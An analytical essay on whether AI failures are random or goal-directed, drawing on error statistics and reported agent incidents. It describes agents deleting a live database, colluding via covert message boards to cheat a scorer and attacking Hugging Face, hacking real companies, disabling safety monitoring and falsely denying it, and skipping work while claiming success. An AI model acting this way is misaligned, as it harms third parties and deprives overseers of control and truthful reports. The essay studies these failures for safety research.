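At 99% reliability per step, this gives about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it gives about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the task a model can complete ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Someone who looked only at single-step accuracy would think progress had nearly stopped.

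Agents can also manage longer tasks by catching and repairing their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand causes lasting damage, and it can again manage about 693 steps. In this simple model, going from five-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks requires cutting the rate of unrepaired mistakes to an eighth, provided the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a human would take.

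Longer horizons therefore imply lower total error, but they don't show how much of the remaining error is bias and how much is variance. An agent that lasts 693 steps might still fail in a different way every time.

METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, had consistent results on many tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. All six runs therefore turned out the same way on about two thirds of these tasks. If random slips caused all the failures, and each task had a 50% chance of success, that would happen on only 3% of them.

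GPT-5's failures at this length were therefore mostly systematic. The tasks it always failed account for at least half of its failures. If each task again counts as a single test, its error-incoherence can't have been much above 0.17, whatever its success rate on the mixed tasks. GPT-5 is an old model, and when it failed a task six times, it may have failed in six different ways. Still, these results fit poorly with the idea that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they go off course at random.

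Cheating is another kind of failure that looks more purposeful than random, because a model that cheats to pass a task is doing what the scoring rewards. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider the higher figure reliable, but such a large difference suggests that the model cheated on many of the longer tasks.

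### Do different models make the same mistakes?

All these tests compare a model with itself, but researchers can also compare the mistakes of different models. If two models get a four-option question wrong by picking at random among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. Agreement above that level suggests that something they share, such as similar training data, leads them to the same mistake.

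*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This counts against the prediction that variance will come to dominate. In the textbook definition, variance is measured across different trained models, so an error that most models share is bias.

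Part of the similarity could come from mistakes in the answer keys, which the estimates for MMLU suggest are common enough to matter. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong on two of them. If two weak models each miss the true answer 40% of the time, picking at random among the other options, they will have given the same answer on about 35% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. For two strong models that miss the true answer only 1% of the time, the figure is about 98%. The strong models' real mistakes are just as unrelated as the weak models', but nearly all their shared "errors" are correct answers to the two faulty questions.

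The questions that strong models still get wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option. The models' errors would then be systematic because the questions are misleading, which wouldn't mean that the models had acquired a common goal.

Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of ensembling different models. If three models check an invoice and all misread an ambiguous date in the same way, a majority vote will approve the mistake.

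## Do real incidents with AI agents look like accidents or pursuit of a goal?

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 offer a rough check of this prediction. If an agent causes harm by accident, the harm should serve no particular aim, and a rerun from the same starting point should often turn out differently. If the agent is pursuing a goal, it should do much the same thing on most reruns, and its actions should work together towards some result.

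The most closely studied incidents look more like pursuit of a goal than like accidents. The agents worked towards one result for hours or days, but that result was usually success at a task somebody had given them. Anthropic looked for other goals in its own models' behaviour and found none.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The deletion looks like an accident because it served no obvious purpose.

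A single run can't show whether the deletion was a random slip. Suppose engineers restored everything to the moment before the deletion and ran the agent 100 more times. If it deleted the data twice, the error-incoherence would be 0.98, and "accident" would be a fair description. If it deleted the data 90 times, the error-incoherence would be 0.1, and the deletion would reflect a dangerous tendency.

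An agent can also delete something as a means to an end. If it deletes a database to clear an obstacle, it has made a terrible decision in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, lists deleting files, using forbidden access keys and crossing security boundaries among the things AIs sometimes do to succeed at difficult tasks. Anthropic calls this tendency "overeagerness".

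### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

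The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no permitted solution, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared ideas on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators used AI to classify the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Getting information about the automated scorer or access to it was a motive for 97 agents, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts was a motive for 89. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agents mostly aimed to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive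 humans.

So the attack was a consistent pursuit of an identifiable aim, but it rested on a mistaken belief. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers. They didn't rely on it because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

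The agents were also disorganized. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful. They sometimes undid one another's work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. The group combined the work of hundreds of agents, so it had a good deal of what the commenter called absolute coherence, but its relative coherence was poor.

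#### Would it happen again?

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent called it malicious and stayed out.

The agents weren't independent, so their behavior is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. They read the same messages, and participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent made a discovery that the others could use. If that agent had failed, hundreds of others might have spent the day on something else. The high figure shows that copies of a model readily follow one another, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would happen if the whole test were repeated.

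OpenAI's attempts to fix an earlier problem were closer to a rerun. Agents were using a message board in late June. OpenAI erased it on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day. By 8 July, new agents had set up two more boards, and the agent that created the main one didn't know about the other. Several researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The tendency to cooperate in cheating therefore seems to be a lasting feature of the models, even if the choice of Hugging Face as a target was partly chance.

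#### Where did the aim come from?

The task gave the agents the aim of passing the test, but its instructions prohibited the methods they used. Their willingness to cheat must have come from somewhere else, most likely training. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training strongly affects whether a model attacks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant that Anthropic had trained in settings that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. The experiment didn't test OpenAI's models, and the simulation was deliberately easy. Still, every model faced the same task, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

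Some agents also had motives besides passing the test. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the others. Many of these volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. But other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and described this as altruism or as helping their peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to share them. A researcher at OpenAI noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

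### Claude models that attacked real companies

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's first report, published in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. That interpretation treats the incidents as industrial accidents. But by September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

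Its clearest evidence concerns a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. If its mistakes had been random, it should sometimes have mistaken simulated systems for real ones and stopped unnecessarily, but its mistakes overwhelmingly favoured continuing.

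Anthropic also reran the models from points partway through the incidents, after changing what the models had just seen. Most incidents lack this kind of evidence.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Effect on the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | No clear change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a system was live on the public internet | The model always abandoned that route |
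| Internal research model | Offered a penalty-free way to end a broken task | The model always quit soon after losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the target was an established business | Almost no change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Contact with the real system fell from about 69% of reruns to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Had the operator prohibit access | Contact stopped completely |

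Each of these models responded to some facts and not to others, rather than acting at random. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but acted as if it had permission, and it made the same mistake about the same company in four separate runs.

However, the agents weren't determined to succeed no matter what. The internal research model gave up readily when it had an approved way to do so. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit as soon as it realised that it had made its task impossible, and it tried seven more times later. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping, and it went on to attack an outside system. Of the four incidents, this one most resembles an industrial accident, with one fault in the software and another in the network. But it also required the agent to attack the system, which the agent did without ever asking whether it was authorised.

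#### When stopping is the accident

The internal research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic said that this was the behaviour it most wanted to see and that it had occurred only in the most recent of its cases. Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

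The warning was justified, because the model consistently continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from the same point. Given up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns.

How worrying this is depends on whether the model effectively makes a new decision each time. If it has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If one early judgement determines what it does, it may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

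#### Rarer failures in newer models

Anthropic then built simulated tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

If avoiding severe harm counts as a single test, error-incoherence is 0.18 for Mythos 5, 0.69 for Opus 5 and 0.67 for Mythos 5.1. By this measure, the newer models' failures are much less consistent. Yet whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had first concluded that their surroundings were simulated. They failed less often, but in the same way. (In these tests the conclusion was correct, and an automated examiner was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.)

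Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training. It found milder forms of self-serving reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but they didn't become more common during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them directly.

Anthropic did find a partial explanation for Mythos 5. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward a model for accepting failure. Anthropic left an early set of these tasks out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

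#### Momentum and forgetting

Mythos 5 also tended to continue whatever it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next decision, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

This resembles the experiment proposed in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, which is to restate a forgotten instruction just before a model goes wrong. But three turns is a short time to forget something, and the original task hadn't included this rule. Anthropic suspects the model's own recent activity overrode the reminder.

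Forgetting does seem to matter in longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a persistent internal model that took unwanted actions, which led the company to pause access to it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. The incoherence in such cases is very lopsided, because the agent loses track of the limits on how to pursue the user's goal but keeps pursuing the goal.

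### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to do this, and reports that one later falsely denied it. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider the cases its most severe.

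An agent with a hidden goal would weaken a monitor, but a careless agent might do the same if the monitor was slowing down its work. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The false denial doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing a goal. An agent might lie to protect a plan or to make its work look better, or it might just give a wrong account of what it did. Engineers could learn more by rerunning the same coding task with a monitor that doesn't get in the agent's way. If the agent still weakened the monitor, carelessness about obstacles would be a poor explanation. OpenAI disclosed the two cases together because they were alike, so they can't show how often agents do this.

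### Three interpretations

#### Seeking apparent success

Redwood Research's essay proposes that current AIs tend to seek the appearance of success. Its author worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and often found that the models skipped parts of large projects, claimed to have finished, and played down any problems. They were most likely to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

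The essay attributes this mainly to training. If graders can't easily tell good work from work that looks good, training rewards both. But the author doesn't think the AIs have a coherent goal of appearing successful. Much of the behaviour seems to come from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training". The AIs might have separate habits of stopping before they run out of space for text, leaving out anything that might visibly fail, and finding excuses for both.

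This is close to the hot mess picture of what goes on inside an AI, but it predicts different errors. Random errors would make an AI understate its achievements about as often as it overstated them, but nearly all the errors described in the essay make the work look better than it is.

Such errors can still count as variance, like those of the saboteur that breaks a different part of a program in each run. If an agent skips a different part of a project each time but always claims to have finished, its errors count as bias only if researchers score the honesty of its reports.

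The evidence is one researcher's experience with tasks that are unusually hard to check, and the essay's author calls the explanation speculative. The author also sees a 70% chance that the exact behaviour described will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar problems to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

#### Unable to question the task

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack wasn't evidence of rogue AI. The essay describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions have set in motion. On this view, a language model whose plan keeps failing can't step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, as a person can, so what looks like rebellion is a limit on its intelligence.

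Mythos 5's momentum fits this description well, but other evidence doesn't. The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether its surroundings were real, and later declared a real company off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become hopeless and tried to quit. So models can question a task, but they do so unreliably.

The essay also gives little support to the prediction that AI failures will look like industrial accidents. A system that always continues the story it is given will make very consistent errors whenever that story leads to harm.

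#### Pursuing a goal

Other observers see the incidents as straightforward pursuit of a goal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented the Hugging Face attack as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the circumvention of restrictions "the most classic alignment failure of all" in his response to OpenAI's account of its long-running model. He compared it to old thought experiments about a genie that understands what its owner wants but doesn't care.

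The comparison fits the Hugging Face agents, which understood their instructions. They often wrote that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. The comparison fits Opus 4.7 less well, which stopped when it learned that it didn't have permission.

Redwood Research's patchwork explanation seems to fit the cases as a whole best. An agent that pursued only high scores wouldn't sacrifice its own score for strangers or quit as soon as it had permission. An agent with separate habits of persisting, cooperating and making excuses might do all of these things, depending on which habit the situation brought out. This supports the idea that capable AIs are internally messy, but not the prediction that their errors will have no consistent direction, because training can push all the habits in a similar direction.

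### Which failures become incidents?

These cases may make AI failures look more purposeful than they usually are. Breaking into a company takes many steps, and an agent that keeps changing direction is unlikely to complete them. In Anthropic's cases, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Suppose agents fail 1,000 times, wandering off course in 900 cases and persistently pursuing an aim by forbidden means in the other 100. If wandering leads to a break-in once in 1,000 times and persistent pursuit once in ten, we should expect 0.9 break-ins from wandering and ten from pursuit. More than 90% of the break-ins would then look purposeful, though only 10% of all the failures were. Deleting a database may take only one command, so a collection of database deletions would include many more accidents than a collection of break-ins.

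The Hugging Face and Claude incidents also happened in tests where people had asked the agents to break into something, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. An agent that has spent hours attacking a permitted target has to change little about what it is doing to attack a forbidden one. Failures in ordinary office work may look quite different.

The number of incidents is also not a reliable measure of how common the tendency is. Anthropic initially found three in 141,006 test runs where a model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Yet when Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The incidents were rare largely because an impossible task, an open internet connection and a model prone to such behavior seldom occurred together.

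METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, the main questions would be what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. The Claude investigation suggests that reruns should be part of the standard procedure, because without them Anthropic might still regard the model that stopped as a success.

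## Would capable but incoherent AI be less dangerous?

Sohl-Dickstein concludes that if AI becomes less coherent as it becomes more intelligent, people should worry less about misaligned AI threatening human survival. This is plausible for one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI works patiently for years to take power. But the conclusion holds only if coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in ability, and the hypothesis doesn't include a rate.

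### The case for reassurance

Sohl-Dickstein compares the risks of an AI without a consistent goal to industrial accidents and misinformation. Engineers know a good deal about preventing accidents, and they don't face an opponent who resists their efforts. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* has expected AI failures of this kind for years and thinks methods based on control theory, such as STAMP and STPA, can reduce them. Safety engineers use these methods to look for unsafe actions that a system's controls would allow even when no part has broken.

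Incoherent failures are also less likely to add up to a large effect. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each mistakenly move €1 into or out of an account at random. The balance will typically change by about €100. If all the copies were trying to fill the account, it would gain €10,000. The actions of a single agent whose aims change from day to day would also tend to cancel out.

Many harms don't cancel out, however. If each of the 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of deleting a customer's database, about 100 customers will lose their data, and no other copy's mistake will restore it. But the total is predictable if the copies fail independently. The number of deletions will almost always be between 70 and 130, whereas 10,000 copies that all respond to the same signal might delete nothing for years and then delete every customer's database in one afternoon.

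Incoherence makes many failures less likely to happen at once, but it doesn't reduce the average damage. It also gives little protection where one failure is enough to cause a disaster, as in a system that warns of nuclear attack.

### The amoebas' argument

The writer Gwern answered the 2023 post with a parody, which RobertM considers a sufficient refutation. In it, amoebas worry that a human told to maximize a food factory's output might wipe them out, killing them with bleach and soap and covering the Earth in crops. But an amoeba researcher finds that smarter creatures are less coherent and concludes that humans are unlikely to do this. People actually do kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them.

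The parody refutes the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Gwern says that greater coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing harm. Sohl-Dickstein never states the premise, and he accepts that incoherent AI would be risky. But to conclude that less coherent AI is less worrying, he needs some premise that connects coherence to harm.

It is reasonable to accept the weaker premise that a powerful agent is less likely to harm others if it is incoherent than if it is equally powerful and coherent. But to conclude that risk falls as AI improves, someone would also have to show that the loss of coherence reduces risk more than the gain in power increases it.

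Gwern also asks whether estimates of an agent's power already account for its incoherence. If a forecaster judges an AI by the projects it completes, its lapses have already lowered the estimate, and lowering it again for incoherence would count them twice.

The parody is limited because humans have not come close to eliminating amoebas. A commenter sympathetic to the hot mess hypothesis argued that an incoherent superintelligence would probably threaten humanity's existence only if humans were a real threat to it, just as people don't hunt down every ant. They added that the future is hard to predict, so a sensible agent wouldn't exhaust a resource it might need later.

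But a powerful species can destroy a weaker one without hunting it. The dodo died out within a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius, partly because ships brought rats and pigs that ate its eggs. Nobody planned this. Whether humans would be more like amoebas or dodos depends on how much an AI's activities would damage things people can't live without, such as farmland and clean water.

### Ability multiplied by coherence

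Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the possibility that a less coherent agent could be more effective. He suggests that, roughly:

effective capability = total capability × the fraction of it applied coherently

Suppose an AI has a total capability of 100 units and applies 80% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 80. Its successor has ten times the capability and half the coherence:

| | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability | Capability not applied coherently |
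|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Successor | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 600 |

The successor is much less coherent than the first AI but five times as effective. It would become less effective than the first AI only if its coherent fraction fell below 0.08.

The last column shows that the successor also puts 30 times as much ability into activity that doesn't serve its objective. Some of that will be harmless waste, such as abandoned drafts, but an AI that can operate machinery or write software can also do more damage when it acts incoherently.

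In reply to the 2023 post, one reader called the product of intelligence and coherence the "general competence factor" and suggested replacing "intelligence" with that phrase throughout the classic arguments about AI risk. The arguments would then no longer assume that intelligence brings coherence. The reader added that developers train for the product, so AIs too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle in the marketplace.

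The formula may understate how much coherence matters for plans that a single lapse would ruin, though. It fits a company whose staff waste half their time, since the company still gets half the work done. But if an agent must complete 50 steps in a row and has a 98% chance of staying on course at each, it has a 36% chance of completing them all. If the chance per step is halved to 49%, the agent will almost never succeed, and ten times the ability may not help. A secret plot against human overseers might be like this, because one careless message could expose it. The formula fits better when an agent can recover from its lapses.

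Sohl-Dickstein thinks experiments can settle which effect is larger, and he proposes measuring effective capability directly. METR's time horizons, which have risen rapidly, come fairly close to such a measure, because finishing a long task takes both ability and persistence. Another commenter on RobertM's critique wondered whether small gains in intelligence might often offset large losses of coherence, but had no evidence for it.

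Greater capability also changes how people use AI. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, people mostly keep current AIs out of high-stakes work and check their output where mistakes would do serious harm. The essay predicts that companies will run more powerful AIs autonomously, at massive scale and with much more freedom to act, because this will be very productive. That would increase the harm from accidents as well as from scheming. If a new model fails a tenth as often, but companies give it 100 times as many tasks and each failure does ten times the damage, the total damage is 100 times as great.

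The same essay offers rough guesses about the risk if an AI company made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. For AIs that triple the speed of AI research, the author puts the risk at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. These numbers mainly concern AIs that deliberately deceive their developers, so someone who believed the hot mess hypothesis might want to reduce them. But even if they cut the 25% figure to a quarter of its size, the result (6.25%) would still be higher than the original 5% for the tenfold case.

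### How much coherence does a takeover need?

The post contrasts ordinary human incoherence with supercoherence, but many people who worry about AI takeover don't think it requires supercoherence. One reader of the post wrote that human levels of coherence would be enough for a second intelligent species to kill or confine people. The reader who proposed the general competence factor already plans for AIs that are about as incoherent as humans, at least at first.

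In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub Kraus imagines giving the US Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wants. Congress ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, but Kraus thinks it would still pursue useful intermediate aims such as gaining resources. He concludes that an agent only needs to be somewhat coherent to pursue such aims. A reader of his notes made a similar point about humanity, which often sabotages itself but still controls what happens to gorillas and trees.

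The Congress thought experiment starts with Congress already holding that much power, so it doesn't show that an incoherent agent could gain it. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire is a better example of how one might. Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro were partners in the conquest, but within a few years they were fighting each other over the city of Cuzco. Almagro's supporters later murdered Pizarro, yet Spain kept Peru for nearly three centuries.

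These examples put an upper limit on how coherent conquerors need to be, but human conquerors also had institutions, written orders and a shared loyalty to keep them coordinated. An AI as incoherent as one person might need something similar. The size of the power gap also matters, since a group with a small advantage could lose it after a few mistakes.

Kraus would rather ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment than how coherent it is, a suggestion he takes from the AI researcher Lauro Langosco. Langosco thinks too much influence will kill humans if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose, and that a system good enough at bringing about outcomes is dangerous whether or not its goals are coherent. Humans may be a hot mess, he argues, but they build helicopters and roads, which would be very unlikely to appear if nobody were trying to make them.

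Langosco's focus on influence better describes what people fear. Coherence still matters, though, because a system that kept demolishing its own half-built roads would have less influence. Influence in this sense is much the same as effective capability, so the disagreement is still about how ability and coherence combine. One advantage of Langosco's version is that someone assessing a particular AI could measure what it achieves without first determining its goals.

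### Would people notice in time?

Sohl-Dickstein's remaining reason for reassurance is that incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". That is probably true of frequent failures. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 100 tasks, a developer who runs 300 tests has a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the mistake happens once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing it. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, the mistake will happen about ten times a day. As models improve, more of their mistakes will become this rare, so developers may see less incoherence even while it makes up most of the remaining error.

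Kraus doubts the claim for other reasons. He asks whether DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, was obviously incoherent at every stage of its development. He also points out that a very clever supercoherent AI could pretend to be less coherent. If so, a model's silly mistakes wouldn't rule out a hidden plan.

Some failures may be too gradual to notice. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) describes what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model keeps giving consistent answers and passing its checks while its output moves steadily further from reality. For example, a hospital might approve a model once and then install a series of updates that each shift its advice slightly in the same direction. Kinne argues that measuring bias and variance can't reveal this drift. She works on research compliance at Harvard and founded a company that sells a way to detect it.

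That goes a little too far, because the drift would show up as bias if the hospital had up-to-date correct answers to compare the model with. Kinne's criticism is stronger when nobody has such answers, or when the hospital keeps reusing an old test. She cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization. So devices can pass official checks and still be faulty, but the faults may have been there from the start rather than developing through drift.

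Even obvious failures reduce the danger only if somebody acts on them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* calls incoherence the most worrying problem in AI safety for this reason. According to the post, Amazon encouraged its programmers to use a poor AI coding tool, its cloud service then suffered several outages, and commercial pressure will keep the company using AI anyway. The post gives no evidence that the tool caused the outages. But it is plausible, as the post argues more broadly, that many small failures could wear down society's ability to solve problems without any one seeming serious enough to make people stop.

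### Could many incoherent models form a coherent whole?

People are inconsistent, but they form companies and armies that pursue one project for decades. If developers can combine AI models in a similar way, each model's incoherence may offer little protection. According to Kraus, Sohl-Dickstein has described losing control of a collection of hot messes as worryingly plausible.

Combining models can make them more reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would almost certainly fail within the first thousand.

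Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent that sees only what it needs for that move. It collects several answers for each move, throwing out any with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

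With p = 0.99 and k = 4, this goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. MAKER completed it without an error using relatively small models that hadn't been trained to reason.

The method depends on the right answer being more likely than any particular wrong one, because voting can't remove systematic errors. It also requires someone to divide the task into small steps whose answers can be compared. Meyerson and colleagues took that division as given, but few real projects can be divided so neatly.

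*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theory of why dividing up work and cross-checking it can keep errors close to zero. The theory assumes the checks are sound and doesn't cover debates between agents, where a persuasive, confident message can be wrong.

A group can also become better at pursuing one goal while paying less attention to others. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write business proposals for situations based on real US enforcement cases. One, for example, was to increase a bank's profits, based on a case in which a lender had discriminated against borrowers. The other two tasks were software projects, including building a news recommender to attract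 as many views as possible, using data in which fake stories tended to get more views.

On average, the teams achieved more of the business goal than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them found the same gap.

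Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how teams divide and coordinate their work. Each agent concentrates on a narrow problem and loses sight of the ethical limits on the whole project. When one agent refuses to take part, the others stop emailing it and carry on. Adding a review stage didn't close the gap.

The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the gap may not be the same size in ordinary work. They also didn't measure whether the teams' errors were more consistent. Still, the results weaken the case that incoherence will keep AI safe. Organization made these agents more effective at the goal their client had set, and the agents that objected had less influence on the result. MAKER divides work much more finely, so an agent that sees only one step would have even less chance of noticing that the whole project was harmful.

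### Two kinds of bias

The goal that a group of AIs pursues may be one that people gave it by mistake. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by splitting bias into two parts:

bias = mesa bias + specification bias

Mesa bias is the average difference between what a model does and what its training objective rewards. Specification bias is the difference between that objective and the one the developers intended. The name "mesa bias" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that is itself an optimizer and may have its own goal.

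For example, a family wants its house kept at 20 degrees, but the developers of its heating controller mistakenly train it to aim for 23. If the controller keeps the house at 28 degrees on average, the mesa bias is 5 degrees and the specification bias is 3, so the total bias is 8.

The two parts can also partly cancel each other. A poorly trained controller might average 21 degrees, two below its training target but only one above what the family wants. If the developers then train it better, it will average 23 and the family will be worse off.

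The table shows invented figures for a controller that starts out too hot and gets better at hitting its target. The last column shows what its error-incoherence would be if the developers had set the right target, with the same mesa bias and variance.

| Version | Mesa bias | Specification bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error-incoherence with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 3 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
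| Middle | 0.5 | 3 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Late | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Training reduces mesa bias and variance because both make the controller miss its target, but it does not reduce specification bias. Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that specification bias would come to dominate the errors of capable models trained on a bad objective.

The table also shows that a trend can mislead. With the wrong target, error-incoherence rises at first and then falls sharply, and the final controller reliably overheats the house. With the right target, error-incoherence keeps rising. If Hägele and colleagues are right that their tasks were well specified, their experiments resemble the last column. Even if those experiments had shown a clear rise in error-incoherence, the errors of a capable model trained on a bad objective could become more consistent.

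### What should researchers work on?

In their revised blog summary, Hägele and colleagues advise worrying relatively more about reward hacking and goal misspecification, and focusing less on aligning and constraining "a perfect optimizer". This advice targets bias, but it is consistent with their prediction that variance will dominate. If models seldom develop coherent goals that nobody trained into them, the main source of coherent misbehaviour will be the objectives that developers did train. The paper's ethics statement also prioritises preventing unpredictable accidents, which are a problem of variance.

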